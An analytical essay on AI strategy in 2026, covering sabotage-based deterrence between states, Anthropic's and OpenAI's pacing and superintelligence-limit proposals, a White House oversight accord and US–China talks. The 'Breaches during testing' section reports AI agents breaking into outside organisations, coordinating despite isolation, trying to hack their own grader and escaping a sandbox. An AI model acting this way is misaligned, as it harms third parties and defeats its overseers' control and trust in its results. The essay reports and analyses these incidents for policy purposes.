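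For the threat of sabotage to work, a government has to see how far its rival's AI project has got, know what would justify an attack, be able to stop the project, and keep the conflict from growing into a war.

### Seeing the danger in time

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether its operator is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Governments have also missed important advances, including the first Soviet atomic bomb and DeepSeek's innovations.

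Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a government's spies detect 90 percent of recursions but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the months without one. If the chance of a recursion in any given month is 2 percent, only about 27 percent of the alarms will be real.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks. They blame this danger on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal, and suggest reducing it by inspecting data centres and checking where chips are. They are right that governments would spy on each other even without the proposal. But a government that has publicly promised sabotage has more reason to act on an uncertain warning, because its threats will lose credibility if it doesn't.

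The threshold for an attack is also hard to set. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. A recursion in Hendrycks and Khoja's sense would mean AI doing all of it with no supervision. A rival that waited for that might act too late, but neither 50 nor 80 percent is an obvious point at which to attack.

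Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion would take place on a company's private computers.

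Hendrycks and Khoja report that Abecassis has almost the opposite worry to Mazarr's, that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. They answer that it would take months to years in most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if waiting for the recursion itself would leave too little time. Deterrence has its best chance if progress happens at an intermediate speed, because no single step may seem worth a war if progress is slow, and there may be no time to act if it is very fast. Chan and colleagues describe one such intermediate case, in which AI research takes about 18 months to accelerate tenfold.

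### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is currently easy to disrupt because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr disagrees about the data centres, and says neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

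An attacker that only wanted to delay the project might not need to hit every site, but the delay could be short. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back by only one year, assuming its factories and suppliers keep working. The researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of the software and trained models would probably survive elsewhere.

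Better software will also make large sites less necessary. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, a number that a government could hide fairly easily. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect international limits on AI to fail in the long run, because better algorithms will let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

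Progress doesn't yet depend mainly on dispersed software, though. Companies still spend enormous sums on data centres, which would make little sense if good algorithms were enough. A rival that attacked those sites would slow frontier development even if it couldn't stop others from matching last year's capabilities on a few thousand chips. Sabotage is therefore more useful for slowing a leader's rapid advance than for preventing superintelligence indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than this, since they hope MAIM will hold "for some years" until states can build something more stable.

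Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be severe enough to deter anyone. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr point out that a country which halts its programme to avoid an attack loses much the same thing as a country that suffers one, so it might as well keep going and hope to escape. Suppose success would leave a country 100 points better off than holding back, and its project has a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage. Racing is worth the gamble unless failure would leave the country at least about 11 points worse off than holding back. If the chance of escape is 50 percent, that figure rises to 100. A saboteur who can't reliably stop the project would therefore have to threaten a much harsher punishment.

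Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than saying MAIM would stop anyone from seeking dominance.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

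Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would strike the territory of a nuclear power, which might not know whether more attacks would follow.

The ladder is supposed to prevent this by leaving room for talks between rungs. But sabotage on the lowest rungs may not be a clear warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, and that early sabotage can tell a rival it has crossed a line. An engineer whose training run fails may blame a bug. Even if she suspects sabotage, her government can't change course to satisfy a rival it hasn't identified. Covert sabotage can slow a project down, but it works as a warning only if a private message goes with it.

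Defending AI projects against sabotage could make escalation more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat of missile strikes would be the only deterrent left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but their nonproliferation policy requires strong security to keep advanced models away from terrorists and thieves. A company can sometimes make a model harder to steal without making its data centre harder to attack, for instance by limiting who may copy the model's files, but often it can't, because better network security keeps out both thieves and saboteurs.

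Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They would prefer the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence-gathering, keep up in AI development, and make their societies more resilient. Both countries would also disperse, hide and defend their data centres so that nobody could hope to destroy them in a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

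If China moved its best chips into hidden, well-defended sites, Mazarr could see a reason for both sides to relax, while Hendrycks would see signs of a bid for dominance. During the Cold War, hidden submarines made the balance more stable because they protected each side's ability to retaliate. Hidden data centres would also protect a country's ability to retaliate if AI helped run its defences, but they would protect the project its rival most feared as well. Mazarr's plan is safer if superintelligence arrives gradually, as he expects, but if one sudden breakthrough could be decisive, hidden sites would make it harder to stop.

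### The security dilemma and preventive war

A security dilemma can drive two countries into a race even if both only want to protect themselves. It is worst when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones, as they often do with AI. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and the same data centre can train models for medical research or weapons design.

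Rendall and colleagues make this dilemma part of a broader case against an AI race. They think the US could be overtaken in a race it helped start, trigger a war, or lose control of AI.

AI increases the danger of war partly because nobody can count it the way they count planes and missiles. Each side can therefore believe it is stronger, and both might go to war expecting to win. One might not even know that the other had already broken into its networks. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several countries have said they will keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system called Dead Hand, and Rendall and colleagues think weaker states might be tempted to do the same as they fell behind.

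A country starts a preventive war because it expects to be much weaker later. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that AI will cause one. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing what looks like ordinary computer research. But the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres. War could also begin over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

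Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading projects or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps draws a different lesson from the same uncertainty, arguing in her chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that developing AGI faster could make relations more stable. If the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, getting through it quickly has some merit. But a faster race gives governments less time to correct mistaken estimates, and a country that learned it had clearly lost might become more desperate.

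Rendall and colleagues consider losing control of AI potentially the worst risk. A race takes time and researchers away from safety and makes it harder for the two countries to study the problem together. They quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials who fear defeat might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, much as some Americans in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red". More developers also increase the risk, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everybody. If five projects each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead.

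Rivals also have a reason to help each other, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues therefore want countries to share what they learn about alignment. The US did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Why a decisive lead is dangerous to pursue

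Pursuing a lead in AI becomes more dangerous for a country as its rivals become more convinced that the lead would bring dominance. Suppose a rival rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the expected harm to itself from attacking the leader at 20, including the risk of nuclear war. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the leader, the rival gains by attacking once it believes its chance of otherwise being dominated is above 40 percent. If it rated the harm of finishing second at only 30, an attack would prevent at most 15 of expected harm, less than the 20 it would bring, so attacking would never be worthwhile.

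IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the size of the lead matters more than who finishes first. A country whose AI stays nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose its place as a great power, so it has much less reason to attack. A modest lead is therefore much safer to hold than an overwhelming one, which is a problem for anyone who defends racing by saying the winner will dominate.

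The threat of attack doesn't always restrain the leader. If the last step to superintelligence took only a few days, the rival might learn of it too late to stop it. But a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack earlier, perhaps while the leader was still building its data centres. Speed therefore protects the leader only if rivals don't know about the project or don't realise how close it is to finishing. Hiding the project would become easier as algorithms improved.

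The leader's nuclear weapons might also deter an attack on its AI project, which would let it race without much fear of war. But if nuclear weapons can protect a project that important, the rival's own weapons should protect the rival from domination too, unless superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power.

Finally, a rival that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to start a war over it. This disbelief may be the leading country's best protection at the moment, and American politicians weaken it whenever they say that whoever wins the AI race wins everything.

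## Anthropic and OpenAI: leading the frontier and calling to slow it

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared a careless race to AGI, but both companies joined the race. In 2026 their leaders began calling for a slower pace, while the companies kept releasing better models.

### Why safety-minded companies compete

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI explained why it was competing. It thought it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

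A company that keeps this promise cares more about a safe outcome than about coming first. But OpenAI would be the one to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it would have a lot to lose by saying yes. The promise also works better when one company is clearly ahead than when companies are weeks apart. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing at the end of 2026, although senior people at both had said AI might soon automate AI research.

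Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They believed that researchers need frontier models to study the dangers of frontier models, and that a company has more influence over rivals and governments if it builds them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the hoped-for effect on rivals a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says once a few have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in those practices.

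Critics object that each new safety-minded competitor speeds up the rest. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and some of OpenAI's staff then left to start Anthropic, so worry about how others would build AGI has twice led people to start another company trying to build it. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He considers this a bad bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate.

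Anthropic's defenders can reply that its rivals would race without it, and by 2026 this was largely true. OpenAI had evidently been working on hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced that model, so the frontier would probably not have slowed much if Anthropic had left the race. It is harder to say how much Anthropic sped up the field in earlier years by attracting investment and giving OpenAI a stronger competitor.

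Amodei also says that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the safety case for being first. A company three months behind the frontier can study nearly the same dangers and set nearly the same example. It would probably lose customers, and with them some of the money it needs for chips, so the need for revenue explains the wish to lead at least as well as safety does.

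### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped this promise for cases where it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

The best argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful companies set the pace. But American developers overtake one another every few months, so Anthropic may often lack a significant lead when its safeguards fall short. The new policy also does little to reassure rivals. If every company promised to pause only when it was well ahead, none would have promised to pause in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

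### Breaches during testing

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and coordinated through messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them.

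Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September an OpenAI agent got out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), citing Euronews, also mentions attacks on government websites in the US and Australia.

These incidents are limited evidence about how dangerous the models are. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so they were more likely to attack something than an agent doing office work. The economic damage was small. The agents attacked somebody else's computers to score well on the test, which didn't require them to want power for its own sake.

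These incidents are stronger evidence about the developers. Developers should be best prepared for an agent to misbehave during a test, yet two of the leading companies failed to contain their systems. The argument that a capability lead brings dominance depends on the leader controlling its own AI, and these leaders did not fully control models much weaker than superintelligence. The incidents don't prove that competition caused the failures, since any company can misconfigure a test, though rushing leaves less time to find the mistake.

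Discussing a rival's accident, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess that depends on attackers' abilities growing faster than defences. He added that every frontier company should act as if the accident had been its own.

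### The turn to pacing

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warn that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

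The signatories want the option to slow down later, not a slowdown now, which makes the statement easier to sign. Even so, many of them would lose money or status if the industry slowed, so their concern is more credible than the same concern from a competitor who had fallen behind. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment is consistent with a trust dilemma, but also with a prisoner's dilemma.

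Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he said that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm that this had been done, rather than stopping all training.

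He thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. To him, studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is plausible, but it would also justify more time at every later stage, since researchers will presumably learn more from each new generation of models than from the last.

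His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

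*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. After the sandbox escape in September, it paused all training and testing of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

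### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

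The accord could make breaches like the summer's less likely, since several people with different loyalties would examine the same controls. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company improves its models. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose a lenient one. It has no legal force, although the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

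Audits can still help with pacing later. If companies ever agree to slow down, each will need on-site auditors whom everyone trusts, and it takes time to hire them and learn what they should look for.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. He proposed five principles for a law that would cover companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also report serious incidents publicly.
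2. A government agency, or outsiders it has licensed, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can stop its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The agency can extend the wait.
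5. The authorities can stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The list follows Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). According to UA.News, Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, but he preferred standards tied to what a model can do. A cap would be easier to check, but it would become less effective each year as algorithms improved. A capability test would still apply to a dangerous model trained on few chips.

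He disclosed several voluntary measures at the same time. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic would also try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own models.

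The February policy might not have required any of this, since it is doubtful that Anthropic had a significant lead. Anthropic's leaders were therefore willing to do more than they had promised. But because that extra restraint was voluntary, rivals can't rely on it when making their own plans.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

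The two proposals differ most on enforcement:

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | How soon a new model may help build the next one, and what a company may train or deploy without matching safeguards | How far superintelligence may exceed people |
| Measure | Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, with capability thresholds that an agency would set | Perplexity alongside other tests, with the first threshold depending on whether people can still monitor the models |
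| Enforcer | Government, with power to stop training, internal use or release | Not specified |

Altman and Brockman's limit is stricter in principle. Under Amodei's rules, a company that met every safety standard could keep improving its models indefinitely, as long as it waited between rounds. Altman and Brockman would restrict even a perfectly aligned system, because people might gradually lose control to something they could no longer understand. But Altman called the limit "a high-level idea", and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that he and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

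Their measure, perplexity, is calculated from the probability *p* that a model assigns to each token that actually comes next in a text. The loss on that token is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower score. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI use the intelligence a model gains from training to predict text, so better prediction is a good sign of a more intelligent model. He published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

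Perplexity has two weaknesses as the basis for a rule, the first being that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, have similar scores in OpenAI's data. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have done little to slow one of the fastest periods in the history of AI.

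The second is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their average losses per token are 2 and 2.5, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character, but they would also need a common set of texts that none of the models had seen in training. Perplexity also doesn't measure what people can do, so someone would still have to decide what score counts as too far beyond human ability.

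Altman and Brockman also want to use other tests, and these problems may be solvable. The lack of an enforcer matters more, because a shared limit protects a careful company only if the least careful one obeys it. The two plans could work together if Congress gave an agency the powers Amodei describes and the agency set the kind of thresholds OpenAI has in mind.

OpenAI has also moved away from the spirit of its charter. In 2018 the company imagined that the field might unite behind whichever careful project was closest to AGI. Altman and Brockman now favour a competitive ecosystem over a race with a single winner, partly because competition prevents power from becoming too concentrated. That is a good reason not to want one company to dominate, even a careful one, but many competitors need common rules far more than a single project does.

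### How much time the waiting periods would buy

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the length of one round of self-improvement, in which a model helps to build the next. With a 60-day wait, a company could complete only about six rounds a year, however fast its systems worked.

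The delay might still be short, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the AI Futures Project's latest model of an intelligence explosion. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These figures depend on a speculative forecast, but even without it, a company loses little by waiting if the model it already uses is almost as good as the new one.

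Four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher about Anthropic's voluntary version. He compares the company to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is six generations away, in which case waiting 14 days per generation would add at most 84 days.

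Even a short wait could be valuable if evaluators used it well. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model cheats on tests or resists instructions, and the agency in Amodei's plan could then extend the wait. But this benefit depends on somebody having the authority to act on bad results, and under the voluntary version Anthropic still holds that authority.

### Tests of sincerity

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* emphasizes this timing, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

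Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a company risks legal action if it makes a false statement to investors in its prospectus. Amodei asked for slower progress rather than none, so new releases don't show that he is insincere. They do show that Anthropic's customers have barely noticed the slowdown so far. An embedded evaluator could settle the question of the dates by checking when pretraining began and what the company did with the extra time.

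David Sacks, who has left the White House, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that suit it and burden its competitors. On the night of Amodei's September essay, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

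Both companies have since slowed down somewhat, so they have partly met his test. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 it wants the law to impose. This gap is poor evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere, because a sincere company in a trust dilemma might make the same choice as an insincere one.

Amodei wants a federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal standard and protection from lawsuits. But UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of its lobbyists then promised revisions, including on whether federal law would override state law. Outside pressure may therefore have improved Anthropic's policy position.

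The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation for another reason. He argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is following the AI debate and is largely wary of the industry. That is a fair description of 2026, but the danger could grow later, when an agency has to set technical thresholds and the companies employ most of the people who understand them. A uniform waiting period would also tend to keep today's leaders in front, even if none of them intended it.

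### Slowing down together

Companies can't simply agree to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

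Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can pause, let evaluators in and publish its safety research without an agreement with a rival. Shared testing methods are also easier to defend than a shared limit on speed, though such a limit would do the most to slow the race.

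Trump's signature on the accord doesn't by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law. A statute could solve the problem, because companies that obey a legal waiting period haven't made a private agreement to wait. It would also bind companies that don't want to take part. This is the best argument for putting the rules into law, and it holds even if Anthropic has selfish reasons for making it.

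### What a pause costs

OpenAI says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost". The claim is plausible, because its rivals kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the sandbox escape. But the effect of the pause is hard to separate from the other things that affected OpenAI's position that autumn, including its rivals' own delays.

In the second essay, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom separated by more than a few months (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and nearly as long as the seven weeks for which the typical leading model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because it continued its smaller research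 projects, and the actual loss won't be visible until the delayed model is due.

A company gives up more by holding back a finished model than by delaying pretraining. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers could have been paying for Mythos during those months. A company that delays pretraining can keep selling the models it already has.

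Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. A reputation for caution may also attract some customers. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that people might judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. A company would lose less by slowing down if more customers thought this way.

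Six weeks matters much less in competition with China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A US law that delayed all the American companies by a few weeks would therefore not need an agreement with Beijing.

The longer slowdown that Amodei wants, an extra year or two, would exceed democracies' lead over China as he describes it. He wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Stricter chip controls, which he supports, might lengthen the lead, but otherwise his plan works only if China slows down too.

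## The US–China AI dialogue and proposals for a moratorium

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began talking about the dangers of AI and agreed on a few modest steps, but neither agreed to slow its AI development.

### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled some details in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announces a channel for contact about incidents. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*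 (2026), has almost the same content but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and lists it seventh of eight outcomes.

The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The difference hardly matters for a hotline but could cause trouble in a treaty. If "superintelligence" means all AI, as it now does in American official language, a ban on superintelligence would also cover chatbots.

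The two sides also disagree about what the relationship is for. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the "fairness" that both presidents had endorsed included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months.

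Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims more fully in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

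Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent's version is closer to a rule than Xi's statement of principle, but it covers only the armed forces rather than all AI.

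### From warnings to a moratorium

These steps are at the bottom of a scale that runs up to a complete halt:

| Step | What a competitor gives up | Position after the Shenzhen meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Some secrecy about failures | Agreed, but with no public definition of an incident |
| Shared testing practice | Some knowledge of models and methods | Bessent expects it |
| Limits on uses | Some speed and freedom in war | Bessent reports a spoken understanding |
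| Pacing | Part of a lead, or a chance to overtake | No agreement |
| Moratorium | The chance to build the banned system first | No agreement |

Warnings take little effort and could prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If similar agents attacked a Chinese ministry, Beijing might suspect American intelligence, and a quick message could explain what had happened. But the message would also reveal that an American model could break into the ministry, and Beijing might not believe the explanation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent's speech, as summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), suggests a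 fairly narrow duty, in which each country would report serious incidents involving its own models.

If shared testing included access to unreleased models, American companies would have to concede more than Chinese ones. British and American evaluators can download Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and test them without restrictions, but Chinese evaluators can't do this with closed American models. Sharing only test methods would be a smaller concession, although a rival could use a test for dangerous hacking skills to learn which skills to train.

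The Shenzhen understanding goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But its two halves don't quite match. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would break a rule that people must be involved in every decision, yet it might not count as a "major military action". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

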